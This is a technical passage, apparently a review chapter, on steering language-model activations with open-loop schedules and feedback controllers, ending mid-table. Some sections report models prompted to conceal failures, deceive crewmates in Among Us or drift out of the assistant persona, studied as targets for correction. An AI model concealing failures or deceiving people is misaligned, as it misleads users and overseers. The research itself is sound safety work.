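A preset push doesn't have to be constant. When Xie steered Gemma 2 towards step-by-step reasoning on school mathematics problems, a strong constant push made the smaller model write "Since Since Since…", and a weaker one avoided the collapse but gave poor accuracy. Xie's remedy was a strength that falls with the number of tokens generated, t:

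α_t = α × (1 / (1 + ωt))^k

Here α is the starting strength, ω sets how soon the decline begins, and k sets how steep it is. The schedule is still open loop, because the strength depends only on the token count. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 4, the first token gets a push of 400, the second 79 and the third 25. By the eighth token the push is below 1.

The direction came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction, and Xie used the direction of one feature linked to worked solutions. Fading steering raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 22.4% to 52.2%, where an answer counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in the output. Adding the word "to" to the prompt gave almost the same result, 51.6%, and eight worked examples gave 69.7%.

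Xie found that steep declines, with k at 3 or 4, worked better than gentle ones. Such a schedule is nearly the same as steering once at the start, so the result supports brief steering for reasoning more than a push throughout. Xie kept the strength constant for the formatting tasks. This makes sense because a model can break a rule about capital letters at any word, while it needs only a little steering to begin a worked solution.

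### Steering tokens at random

Another way to reduce the dose is to steer only some of the tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues decide this with a biased coin:

h′ = h + mαv, where m is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

Each token is steered with probability p, independently of the others, so p is the expected share of tokens steered. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with texts of up to 128 tokens and separate classifiers to score toxicity and emotion. The steering strength α was chosen with every token steered and stayed the same for every value of p. This puts sparse steering at a disadvantage, since the best strength tended to rise as p fell.

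On Llama, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction that came from steering all of them. For fear and sadness, steering 70% of the tokens (p = 0.7) achieved over 75% of the full effect. Each effect is the change in the classifier's probability compared with no steering.

| Share of tokens actually steered | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
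| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

The claim that most pushes are redundant holds much better for toxicity than for fear. For toxicity, steering a ninth of the tokens gives nearly half the effect of steering 87% of them. For fear, steering a ninth gives about 5% of the effect of steering 87%, and steering half gives 43%. One possible reason is that changing a few words can turn a text away from abuse, whereas a neutral text needs a lot of frightening material before a classifier labels it fearful.

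Steering fewer tokens also does less harm to the writing. In later experiments, Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B against toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions. They measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable to a language model and often indicates poor fluency. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 30.2 with half the tokens steered at random, 39.9 with 80% steered and 41.2 with all of them steered, so most of the benefit of steering fewer tokens was lost by 80%. GPT-5 mini, acting as a judge, preferred the half-steered answers to unsteered ones 50.1% of the time, but preferred the fully steered answers only 43.2% of the time.

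In both sets of experiments, the program restored the activation to its original length after each push, kept its projection onto v within fixed limits, and penalised repeated words. In one comparison from the coin-flip paper, these safeguards together cut perplexity from about 82 to 30. Enforcing the projection limits depends on the running model's activations, so the method isn't purely open loop, although the choice of which tokens to steer is.

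### What a timer can miss

Like one-time steering, a preset schedule can't respond when the text changes course. The right strength also varies between prompts, so a single value of α will be too weak for some and too strong for others. In the theory of steering strength, the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context. Gao and colleagues recorded the strength at which a concept first appeared for each prompt, and found that prompts requiring nearly the same change in activations could still need quite different strengths.

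An operator can reduce the second problem without feedback during generation by choosing a strength for each prompt before the answer begins. This is hard because similarity between prompts was a poor predictor of the strength they needed. Constant steering can also seriously damage other abilities, as Bao and colleagues' arithmetic results showed. They steered every token at full strength, so a weaker or sparser schedule might have done less harm, but we can't tell from their results how much of the steering effect it would have kept.

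Defenders of preset steering can reply that a simple schedule may get most of the benefit. The coin takes no account of what the model is writing, yet tossing it for every token removed most of the toxicity that full steering removed. A schedule can also use general knowledge about timing. In another version of the experiment on Gemma, Eshraghi and colleagues tossed the coin once per text and, if it came up for steering, pushed only the first 32 tokens. With p = 0.9, this steered 27% of all tokens and reduced toxicity by 0.230, compared with 0.193 when they scattered a similar number of pushes at random. Fear also increased slightly more, by 0.070 compared with 0.055.

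The strength of this reply depends on how many tokens the operator is willing to steer. Eshraghi and colleagues compared random steering with gates that use a reading to pick the tokens. At the smallest shares of steered tokens, the gates shifted behaviour two to three times as far as random steering, but the difference shrank as the share grew.

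## The case for measuring at every token and correcting

A model writing a sad story doesn't need steering at every token. In the middle of a funeral scene, the next few tokens will probably be sad anyway. Steering there adds little sadness, and Eshraghi and colleagues argue that it still moves the activation away from its range in training, which reduces fluency. Later, the story may turn to train timetables, where the same steering could make a real difference. Steering at fixed intervals or at random treats both passages alike. A controller that measures at every token can steer only during the timetable passage, as long as its measurement reflects how sad the text is.

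Eshraghi and colleagues estimate that taking a reading, by projecting an activation onto a vector, requires about a millionth of the computation that the model needs for one token. The more important choice is how to use the reading. The simplest rules use only the reading from the current token. Others also use readings from recent tokens, so that they can respond differently to a brief dip and a lasting decline.

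### Correcting only the tokens that fall short

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues tested two rules based on the current reading. They gave chat models a malicious system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told the models to conceal a failure or brush off distressed users. They then tried to restore honesty or compassion through steering.

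The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate the activations of good responses from those of bad ones. It supplies a direction v of length one and a boundary m. Both rules leave a token alone if its projection ρ = ⟨h, v⟩ is at or above m. Below the boundary, target-projection steering moves the token to a fixed value s:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

Mirrored projection makes the push proportional to the distance from the boundary:

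h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

With α = 1, a token ends as far above the boundary m as it started below. In control terms, m − ρ is the error and 2α is the gain. Suppose m = 2 and s = 6, and two tokens have projections ρ of 1.9 and −1. The target rule moves both to 6, with pushes of 4.1 and 7. The mirror rule with α = 1 pushes the first token, which is already near the boundary, by only 0.2 and the second by 6.

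The settings that worked best pushed much further than this. For honesty, the target s was 36 standard deviations above the average projection of an honest response. This moves tokens far beyond where honest responses normally lie, although 36 is less extreme than it sounds because these are standard deviations of whole-response averages, which vary less than single tokens. The mirror rule used α = 4, which moves a token from one unit below the boundary to seven units above it.

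The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than most steering experiments use. Another language model scored honesty and compassion from 0 to 100. The accuracy columns show scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The unsteered model gets 82.2% on it.

| Condition | Honesty | Exam accuracy with honesty steering | Compassion | Exam accuracy with compassion steering |
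|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 93 | – | 81 | – |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| Fixed push | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target projection | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirrored projection | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

The fixed push restored good behaviour about as well as the two rules did, so the case for measuring depends on the exam results. Mirrored projection lost about three points at most. Target projection did well with compassion, but with honesty it lost more than the fixed push. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to ordinary text projecting near or below the boundary on Llama, which led the rule to correct exam questions as if they were lies. On a second model, Qwen3.6 27B, target projection lost only 0.6 points with honesty steering, but the fixed push restored more honesty, scoring 80 against 66 for target projection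 and 54 for mirrored projection.

The advantage was clearer on toxicity, which the researchers added to test the rules on a behaviour they weren't designed for. All three methods raised Llama's non-toxicity score from 20 to about 80 or more. The researchers also steered the model on ordinary instructions and had a judge compare its answers with unsteered ones. At the strength that had restored civil behaviour, the judge preferred the answers steered with a fixed push only 6% of the time. It preferred the answers steered by the two rules 44% to 53% of the time at every strength tested, which means little or no loss of quality. The toxicity scores and the preferences come from steering at slightly different layers, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

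The rules also had fewer side effects than the fixed push in conversations. Herbster and colleagues simulated 40 ten-turn conversations with a distressed user. All three methods kept the model compassionate, but with the fixed push its answers became less coherent over the conversation, and the share of repeated four-token sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18%. Repetition rose less with target projection and did not rise with mirrored projection. In 20 shorter conversations about concealed failures, all three methods kept the answers coherent, but the fixed push again produced the most repetition.

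In these experiments, the researchers steered every token, including those in the malicious instruction. When they steered only the tokens the model wrote, honesty under the target rule fell from 77 to 42, compared with 24 for the unsteered model. Compassion fell less, from 75 to 62. Much of the honesty benefit therefore came from changing how the model processed the instruction, which one-time steering could also do. The researchers didn't test steering the prompt alone, so we can't tell how much of the benefit that would keep.

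The honesty direction also worked when nobody had told the model to lie. In *Among Us*, a game in which impostors deceive their crewmates, steering the two impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. The researchers didn't test a fixed push in the game, so the result doesn't show that the readings were necessary, although feedback should suit a setting where reasons to deceive arise during play. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, a fixed push raised the honesty score from 53.6% to 77.1%, compared with 75.5% for the mirror rule and 81.2% for the target rule.

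### A floor for the assistant persona

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies a similar rule to a broader property, how closely a model behaves like the helpful assistant its training produced. Models sometimes slip out of this role and become harmful or bizarre, which is called persona drift. The paper identifies a direction in several models that captures how far the model is in its assistant role, and reports that movement along this direction predicts drift.

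Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum for the projection despite its name. With v scaled to length one and τ as the minimum, the rule is:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − ρ)v

The rule leaves a token's projection unchanged if it is above τ and raises it to τ if it is below. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections of 912,000 responses, in which the models acted either as the assistant or as other characters. This is close to the average for ordinary assistant responses, so the rule probably also makes small changes to many tokens that need no correction.

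Capping had useful effects only when the researchers applied it at several layers at once, whereas Herbster and colleagues steered at a single layer. This is possibly because capping only brings tokens to a typical value, while the rules Herbster and colleagues used push tokens far past it.

Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the work, says that monitoring the projection can detect the start of drift, and that capping stabilises models in situations that would otherwise lead to harmful outputs. Feedback suits drift because nobody can schedule a correction without knowing when a conversation will go wrong. A constant push towards the assistant would need no schedule, but it would also act on the many conversations that never drift.

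A program that measures every token can still steer far too hard if its minimum is too high. In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a version of an earlier method, MERA, that uses the same formula and raises any projection below a threshold exactly to that threshold. They had set the threshold on a spam-filtering dataset. In a test of refusals with Gemma 2 2B, the rule raised perplexity to 18.1, compared with 6.9 for a constant push, and a sample answer broke down into repeated fragments.

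### Letting the reading set the strength

Vogels and colleagues try to prevent this by making the limit depend on the activations. They record the activations of prompts on which the model shows the desired behaviour and reduce them to their main directions of variation. At each token, their method chooses the largest α that keeps h + αv within the range of these examples, which only requires solving a quadratic equation. The limit is the distance from the examples' centre that includes 95% of them, measured relative to how much they vary in each direction.

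On three open-ended writing tasks, the method changed the behaviour of all six models tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters, more on average than steering at either of two constant strengths. On Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected 64% of the answers that had lacked the desired behaviour, compared with 36% for the better constant strength. On all six models, its text had somewhat higher perplexity than text steered at the weaker constant strength. The comparison included only two constant strengths, so a well-tuned one might have come closer to the method's results.

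A classifier can also set the strength. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train one at each layer to estimate the probability c that an activation comes from undesired text. For a simple steering vector, the push becomes:

h′ = h + cαv

The push ranges from almost nothing for neutral text to nearly full strength for clearly toxic text. In the main experiments, the classifier needs only 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones for training. It learns from the average activation of each sentence, because it is often unclear which tokens make a sentence toxic, but it then scores one token at a time.

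The researchers compared the methods, each at the strength that removed the most toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowering exam accuracy by at most 3%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the constant push reduced toxicity from 29.4% to 14.2%, and the scaled push to 9.8%. On Gemma 2 2B, toxicity fell from 18.5% to 4.5% with the constant push and to 3.5% with the scaled one. Measuring damage on Wikipedia text favours a method that leaves neutral text alone. This is a fair test for a safety filter that handles mostly harmless requests, but it doesn't show how well the model writes when the steering is active.

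In one demonstration, researchers steered a model away from bananas. Under a constant push, the model continued the opening of a fairy tale with remarks about programming. With the classifier, it continued the tale even though the push was twice as strong.

The learned strengths in *Steer Like the LLM* have a different purpose, to reproduce the uneven effect that a prompt has on the activations. At each token, the method multiplies the steering vector by:

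λ = max(0, w·h + b)

Training adjusts w, b and the vector. In one version, it makes the steered activations as similar as possible to those the model would have if it were given a written instruction. In another, it makes the model more likely to generate the text it produced when given that instruction.

Heyman and Vandeputte compared token-specific steering strengths with constant steering trained in the same way, using formatting instructions and steering at a single layer. With constant steering, Gemma 2 2B followed 10.7% of the instructions, no better than without steering. With token-specific strengths, it followed 54.9%. The overall strength was fixed at 1 for both methods, so stronger constant steering might have done better.

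Token-specific steering had a smaller advantage over constant steering when Heyman and Vandeputte steered at every layer instead of one. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards traits such as flattery and compared methods at the level of coherence that prompting gives. They scored how strongly the trait appeared from 0 to 100. With steering at one layer, the constant method scored 50 and the token-specific method 75. With steering at every layer, they scored 91 and 96, and prompting scored 96. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers can redistribute a constant push to the tokens where it belongs. If so, the model itself does part of what a controller would do.

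These results also suggest that uniform target projections may be the wrong goal. A prompt's effect varies from token to token, so a rule that gives many tokens the same projection doesn't imitate it, and prompting usually does less damage than steering. This objection applies less to a rule that only sets a minimum, because projections above the minimum can still vary.

### A controller with a memory

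None of these rules uses earlier readings. Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), the controller from Eshraghi and colleagues that keeps a fading average of recent errors, does. The strength of each push is set beforehand, and the controller decides only whether to steer the current token. It works in five steps:

1. Take the projection of the activation onto v, or onto −v if the aim is to reduce the behaviour. Subtract the average projection from a set of calibration texts and divide by their standard deviation. The result, ŝ, is the standardised reading, which is higher when the text is closer to the goal.
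2. Subtract the reading from the setpoint to get the error: e = 0.75 − ŝ.
3. Update the running average of errors: ē = 0.8 × (previous ē) + 0.2 × e.
4. Compute the probability of steering: p = p₀ + 1.0 × e + 0.2 × ē. Replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1.
5. Toss a coin that comes up "steer" with probability p.

The running average is a leaky integral, in which each error loses a fifth of its weight with every new token. The bias p₀ controls how much the controller steers overall. The researchers adjust p₀ on held-out texts until the controller steers the desired share of tokens, which they call the budget.

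With illustrative values of p₀ = −0.4 and a running average of 0.75, a token with a reading of 0 has an error of 0.75 and a steering probability of −0.4 + 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.5. If the reading is half a standard deviation lower, the result is just over 1 and the controller always steers. If it is half a standard deviation higher, the result is just below 0 and the controller never steers. The random draw therefore affects the decision only within a band about one standard deviation wide, and for most tokens outside it the controller acts like a threshold.

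The memory has a modest influence at these settings. If the same error persists, the two terms together raise p by 1.2 times the error. If an error of the same size switches sign at every token, the factor is 1.02. A lasting decline therefore gets about 17% more weight than rapid fluctuations.

The setpoint hardly affects the results of these experiments. Raising it would increase the error at every token by the same amount, and so raise every probability equally. Recalibrating p₀ to the same budget would then cancel the increase, apart from a small difference over the first few tokens. A thermostat uses more heat on a cold day, but the researchers fixed the average number of pushes in advance, so their experiments test whether readings help to choose which tokens to steer, not whether a controller can hold a behaviour at a chosen level.

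### Results at equal budgets

Eshraghi and colleagues compared CLABS with a simpler, memoryless gate that steers whenever the projection is below a threshold, with random steering, and with gates based on other signals, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token. All the gates used the same vector and strength and steered nearly the same share of tokens. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, aiming to reduce toxicity, increase fear and increase sadness.

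CLABS and the memoryless gate changed behaviour more than the other gates on both models and all three goals. By steering about half the tokens, CLABS achieved 89 to 92% of the emotional shift from steering every token. In the earlier coin-flip experiments on Llama, steering half the tokens at random produced less than half as much fear as steering nearly all of them.

They also preserved fluency better. The next table compares their perplexity with the earlier figures for random steering against toxicity on Gemma, where perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered. The last column shows how often two judges, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one when half the tokens were steered.

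| Gate | 20% of tokens | 50% of tokens | 80% of tokens | Steered answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 | 50.1% / 52.3% |
| Threshold, no memory | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 57.1% / 56.4% |
| CLABS | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 | 56.2% / 55.6% |

These differences in perplexity are large for methods that steer equally often, which is good evidence that the choice of tokens matters. The pattern was the same on Llama, where perplexity was 22.3 when CLABS steered half the tokens and 36.9 with full steering.

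The preferences deserve less weight because neither model had been trained to follow instructions. When asked how to become an author, unsteered Gemma replied like someone on a forum asking the same question. Comparing two such replies reveals little about a useful assistant. Prompting is also a weak baseline here. CLABS and the memoryless gate changed behaviour more than a written instruction did, except at the smallest budgets, but instructions have much less effect on a model without that training.

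Steering towards fear made the answers worse with every gate. With half the tokens steered, GPT-5 mini picked the CLABS answers over unsteered ones 44.6% of the time, compared with 40.7% for random steering and 46.9% for the memoryless gate. Another gate doesn't measure fear. It steers the tokens whose activations the sparse autoencoder can reconstruct most accurately, and it scored 47.3%. It changed behaviour less than CLABS did, but its score suggests that choosing tokens by their fear reading isn't the only way to protect quality.

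### How much the memory adds

The memoryless gate came close to CLABS in most of these comparisons. Its perplexity was slightly higher, but the judges usually rated its answers as good or slightly better. Eshraghi and colleagues recommend CLABS for small budgets, where they find its lead clearest, and call the memoryless gate competitive for larger ones.

The researchers also ran an ablation study on CLABS, in which Gemma continued toxic prompts for up to 64 tokens with half the tokens steered. They recalibrated each version to the same budget and averaged the results over three runs.

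| Version of the gate | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity (8.4 without steering) |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop: same probability at every token | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Memory only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current error only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both (CLABS) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

The full controller removed twice as much toxicity as the open-loop gate for the same number of pushes. Correcting for the current error alone produced three quarters of that gain. Adding the memory contributed another 0.03, while the standard deviation across runs was 0.02 for both versions. This experiment gives good evidence that measuring helps, but the added benefit of memory is small and less certain.

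A short memory may be of little use in short texts. The running average covers about five tokens, often less than a sentence, and no test went beyond 256 tokens. If a story became gradually more cheerful over a thousand words, the current reading and the five-token average would fall together, so the average would add little information. A longer memory could separate a slow change from the ordinary variation between sentences, but these experiments didn't try one on longer texts. Slower integration also makes the controller react more slowly, although the paper's stability analysis allows it.

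### Feedback in the open-loop methods

Every method, including random and full steering, uses some feedback, because the projection limits described earlier keep each steered token's projection onto v between 0 and 40. The comparison therefore doesn't fully separate open-loop from closed-loop control.

When the goal is to reduce toxicity on Gemma, the lower limit on the projection often determines the size of the push. The vector points towards toxic text, and the strength is −35. A token with a projection of 20 would land at −15, but the limit brings it back to 0, and a token at 5 also ends at 0. Unless a token starts above 35, it ends at 0, so the size of the push depends on where it started. This amounts to target-projection steering with a target of zero, even when the tokens to steer are chosen by coin flip.

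Because of the limit, the open-loop methods already adapt the size of their pushes, so the experiments don't show how a fixed push would have performed. CLABS and the memoryless gate favour the tokens with the most toxic readings, which the limit allows to move furthest. Their advantage over random steering may therefore come from larger pushes as well as better timing. The lower limit would also raise a token from −10 to 0, towards toxicity. Full steering includes such tokens, while the informed gates tend to skip them.

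Steering towards fear has a milder version of the same problem. The strength on Gemma is 30, but a token with a projection of 25 can move by only 15 before it reaches the upper limit of 40. The limit probably matters much less on Llama, where the strengths are between 2.5 and 4. CLABS and the memoryless gate also led on Llama, which suggests that the limit doesn't account for their whole advantage.

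## Feedback across layers, and whether it counts as closed loop

A layer loop corrects the model within a single token, as the activation passes through the layers. Two research groups have built steering methods on this idea, but they disagree about whether one of the methods uses feedback.

### PID Steering

Nguyen and colleagues apply the standard PID controller with layers in the place of time. The error at layer k is the usual steering vector for that layer, r(k). It counts as an error because perfect steering would make the average activation of the texts without the behaviour match that of the texts with it, and bring r(k) to zero. The push at layer k is then:

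u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + r(1) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

If K_i and K_d are zero, only K_p r(k) remains, which is ordinary steering with strength K_p. Nguyen and colleagues therefore classify the popular steering methods as proportional controllers, and argue that they share the weakness of such controllers, a steady-state error.

Their argument follows the average error from one layer to the next. A layer transforms whatever enters it, and for small differences this is roughly a multiplication by a matrix A:

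r(k+1) = A [r(k) − u(k)] + w

The disturbance w arises mainly because the layer treats individual texts differently, so their average doesn't behave exactly like a single text. With proportional control, the error stops shrinking once each layer adds as much error through w as the push removes.

An invented example with one number per layer shows how this happens. Let A = 1, w = 0.2 and K_p = 0.5, and let the error start at 1. It falls to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, and settles at 0.4, where each push halves the error and the disturbance adds 0.2 back. Raising K_p to 1 would still leave an error of 0.2.

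The integral term can remove this remainder because it still applies a correction when the current error is zero. With K_i = 0.1, the error in the example falls to 0.7, 0.45 and 0.26, and nearly reaches zero after five layers. By then the sum of past errors is larger than needed to cancel the disturbance, and only negative errors can reduce it, so the error overshoots to about −0.09 before returning to zero.

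The derivative term is meant to limit this overshoot by weakening the push while the error is falling. Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that it reduces the first overshoot, but the proof compares the controllers only at the last step before the peak. It assumes everything up to that step is identical, even though the derivative term has already changed the error by then. In the example, adding K_d = 0.2 slightly increases the overshoot, to about 0.11, because the error falls more slowly and the sum has more time to grow.

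The stability proof for the integral term is also flawed. It bounds the error with a pair of equations whose solutions shrink from layer to layer only because of a sign mistake. With the correct sign, the bound grows, so the proof doesn't establish stability. The simple example does settle, so the idea may well be sound, but the general result needs a different proof.

The measured error curves support the idea better than the proofs do. Nguyen and colleagues tracked how much of the initial error remained at each layer in two models, an untrained one with 150 layers and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They report that proportional control left a constant error, that adding an integral term removed it after a large overshoot, and that adding a derivative term made the overshoot much smaller. The curves show only the error along its original direction, so they would miss any error that had rotated into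 a different direction. The untrained model also gives the error more room to settle, since it has several times as many layers as most models in steering experiments.

### Toxicity results

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect on text by having two models continue 1,000 prompts from a collection that tends to draw out toxic language. They used a classifier to count the toxic continuations and averaged the results over ten runs. The closest comparison is with Mean Activation Transport (Mean-AcT), which also computes its vectors one layer at a time but has no integral or derivative term.

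| Method | Toxic continuations, Gemma 2 2B | Toxic continuations, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 5.80% |
| Mean-AcT, all layers computed at once | 1.12% | 1.78% |
| Mean-AcT, computed layer by layer | 0.68% | 1.21% |
| PID Steering, computed layer by layer | 0.51% | 0.72% |

The added terms helped on both models, but on Gemma the gain was about two texts in a thousand, and results for both methods varied by 0.21 percentage points between runs. Accounting for lower layers when computing the vectors made a larger difference on Gemma, reducing toxicity from 1.12% to 0.68%. Measured toxicity was higher overall when a language model judged the texts, but the methods ranked in the same order.

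On Gemma, PID Steering reduced general ability slightly more than layer-by-layer Mean-AcT did. Exam accuracy fell from 53.1% to 51.3%, compared with 51.8% for Mean-AcT, and perplexity on Wikipedia text was also a little higher. The integral term adds up vectors from all the lower layers. These vectors often point in similar directions, so part of the term's benefit may come simply from stronger steering. In a search over the three gains on the same model, toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain K_i rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off.

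### Feedback in the design or in the running model

Nguyen and colleagues describe PID Steering as closed loop. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object that it is effectively open loop because it relies on control signals computed offline.

PID Steering comes in two versions, and the simpler one uses no feedback. It computes every r(k) from a single run of both sets of texts through the unsteered model, so the measurements can't reflect the effects of steering.

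The other version, which produced the toxicity results, works upwards one layer at a time. The researchers apply the steering vector computed for one layer, run the texts through to the next layer, measure the remaining difference, and use it to compute the next vector. This is feedback because the vector for layer 12, for example, depends on how the model responded to the vectors applied at earlier layers.

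Both versions produce one fixed vector per layer. When the model later answers a user, the program adds these vectors regardless of the activations, so Skifstad and colleagues are right that this is open loop by the usual definition. Similarly, a heating engineer could run a house on a thermostat for a winter, record the average heat supplied at each hour, and program a timer to repeat it. The thermostat would have improved the timer's schedule, but the timer still couldn't supply more heat when someone opened a window.

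The analysis by Nguyen and colleagues shows what such a schedule leaves uncorrected. With proportional control, the remaining mismatch for an individual text is:

(K_p − 1) × (average error) − (this text's deviation from the average error)

At K_p = 1, the first part vanishes, but the second remains in full. Feedback during design can correct for the average text, but the program has to measure the text the model is processing to correct for that particular text.

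Directional ablation, which Nguyen and colleagues count as a proportional controller, is outside this dispute. The size of the change depends on the current activation, so it is a simple closed-loop rule with a setpoint of zero. *Closing the Loop*, a paper on models that generate music, avoids the ambiguity by separating Spatial PID from Temporal PID, in which a closed-loop controller adjusts the strength at every generated step.

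### Activation-LQR

Activation-LQR, the alternative from Skifstad and colleagues, measures the activations at every layer as the model generates text. It adapts the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a controller that engineers have used since the 1960s to balance the size of an error against the effort needed to correct it.

The reading at layer k is the projection of the current token's activation h_k onto a unit-length steering vector v_k. The setpoint is the distance between the two group means at that layer, multiplied by a strength λ that the operator chooses. If the means are 5 apart at one layer and 20 apart at another, λ = 1 gives setpoints of 5 and 20. Scaling the setpoint this way accounts for differences in the typical size of activations across layers.

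The controller also needs to predict what each layer will do to a push from below. Skifstad and colleagues approximate every layer by a matrix of its local rates of change, called the Jacobian, which they compute at the average activation of the desirable texts. They then choose the pushes that minimise a total cost:

cost = the sum over layers of Q × (error)² + R × (size of push)²

A higher Q makes the controller correct errors more fully, and a higher R makes it disturb the model less. For example, suppose that a layer doubles any error that enters it and that the controller pushes after the layer. If Q and R are both 1, the controller minimizes the squared error plus the squared push. An error of 1 comes out of the layer as 2. The sum is 4 if the controller does nothing, and also 4 if it removes the error completely with a push of 2. A push of 1 leaves an error of 1 and gives the smallest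 possible sum, 2, so the controller corrects half of the error.

With many layers, the calculation starts at the top and works down, so that the choice at each layer allows for everything above it. It produces one gain matrix K_k per layer, and the push is:

u_k = (setpoint − ⟨h_k, v_k⟩) K_k v_k

The term in brackets is the error, which the program measures again at every layer and token. If the reading is above the setpoint, the error is negative and the controller pushes the reading back down. The rest of the formula stays fixed during generation. The matrix K_k turns v_k into the direction that is best according to the predictions, and the program could compute their product, a single vector, in advance.

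Activation-LQR is therefore closed loop in the running model. The strength of its push depends on the current activation, although it too relies on directions and gains calculated offline. It is a proportional controller, with no integral term to remove a lasting error, and its penalty on pushes leaves some error by design.

### Is one set of gains enough?

Computing the Jacobians takes a lot of time and memory, so Skifstad and colleagues compute them once and reuse the gains for every prompt and token. This works only if a layer responds to small changes in much the same way regardless of the text.

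They tested this on Gemma 2 2B by computing 50 Jacobians per layer from different prompts and comparing the directions each matrix amplifies most. For unrelated prompts, the similarity between these directions, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. When all the prompts were about clouds, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. The same broad pattern appeared in three other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

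These figures show shared structure, though a similarity of 0.5 is modest for the middle layers, where much steering happens. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* reports that a linear system can reproduce a model's prediction almost exactly for a given input. That supports linear approximation around a single text, but fixed gains also require the approximation to hold across texts.

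Skifstad and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how far the activations can deviate from a reference path through the layers. The bound is the sum of the starting deviation and each layer's approximation error, each multiplied by how much the later controlled layers shrink or enlarge it. If those layers shrink deviations enough, early errors fade. The approximation errors grow with the square of the deviation, so the guarantee weakens quickly when the activations are far from the path.

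In ten test runs on Gemma, the measured deviations stayed within the limit. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers had estimated one of the limit's constants from sampled runs of the same kind. With adversarial prompts, or Japanese prompts steered along a path for computer code, the limit became looser but tracking remained stable.

The theorem covers a slightly different controller, one that corrects the whole deviation from the reference path, whereas activation-LQR measures only the part along v_k. It also concerns activations within one pass through the layers, so it gives no guarantee about the text the model generates.

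### Testing live readings against offline vectors

For a fairer comparison, Skifstad and colleagues added their own method, Setpoint-PID, a PID controller that uses the same live error as activation-LQR. They then reran the earlier methods on 1,000 toxicity prompts, five times per model. The table gives the share of toxic continuations, with the perplexity of the generated text in brackets.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
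|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16% (8.95) | 5.14% (6.74) | 3.26% (8.30) |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50% (8.70) | 0.72% (7.92) | 3.64% (10.03) |
| PID Steering, offline | 0.86% (8.20) | 0.70% (7.59) | 3.52% (8.99) |
| Setpoint-PID, live | 0.80% (11.68) | 0.66% (8.10) | 0.60% (8.17) |
| Activation-LQR, live | 0.18% (12.26) | 0.12% (8.35) | 0.12% (9.01) |

In this rerun, PID Steering lost its advantage over Mean-AcT, which did better on Gemma and almost equally well on Llama. In both papers, the researchers' own method did best, and gains and other settings matter a great deal for all these methods. The small lead that Nguyen and colleagues found is therefore not strong evidence that integral and derivative terms help.

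The effect of live readings depends on the model. The two PID methods were nearly tied on Gemma and Llama, though Setpoint-PID produced text with higher perplexity. On Qwen, offline PID had no useful effect, while Setpoint-PID removed more than four fifths of the toxicity without raising perplexity. The Qwen result is the clearest evidence that measuring during generation can help.

However, the older Activation Addition method, which uses a fixed vector, also reduced toxicity on Qwen to 0.16%, close to the result for activation-LQR. But it lowered exam accuracy from 79.4% to 61.2%, while accuracy with activation-LQR was 78.5%. On this model, live readings mattered less for removing toxicity than for preserving the model's other abilities.

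Activation-LQR had the lowest toxicity on all three models, but it made the text somewhat less fluent. Its perplexity rose from 8.95 to 12.26 on Gemma and from 8.96 to 22.35 on Qwen2.5 3B, although Setpoint-PID did far worse on the latter, at 376. The two live methods were closer on larger models. With Qwen2.5 32B, Setpoint-PID reduced toxicity from 3.72% to 0.28% and activation-LQR reduced it to 0.22%, with almost the same perplexity.

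### How much the predictions add

Setpoint-PID and activation-LQR use the same readings and setpoints, so comparing them shows the benefit of predicting how later layers will respond. Skifstad and colleagues varied λ on a set of highly toxic prompts. The next table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B. Without steering, 33.2% of the model's continuations were toxic, and variety, the share of word pairs in the output that are distinct, was 0.62. Variety drops when the text becomes repetitive.

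| λ | Toxicity, Setpoint-PID | Variety, Setpoint-PID | Toxicity, activation-LQR | Variety, activation-LQR |
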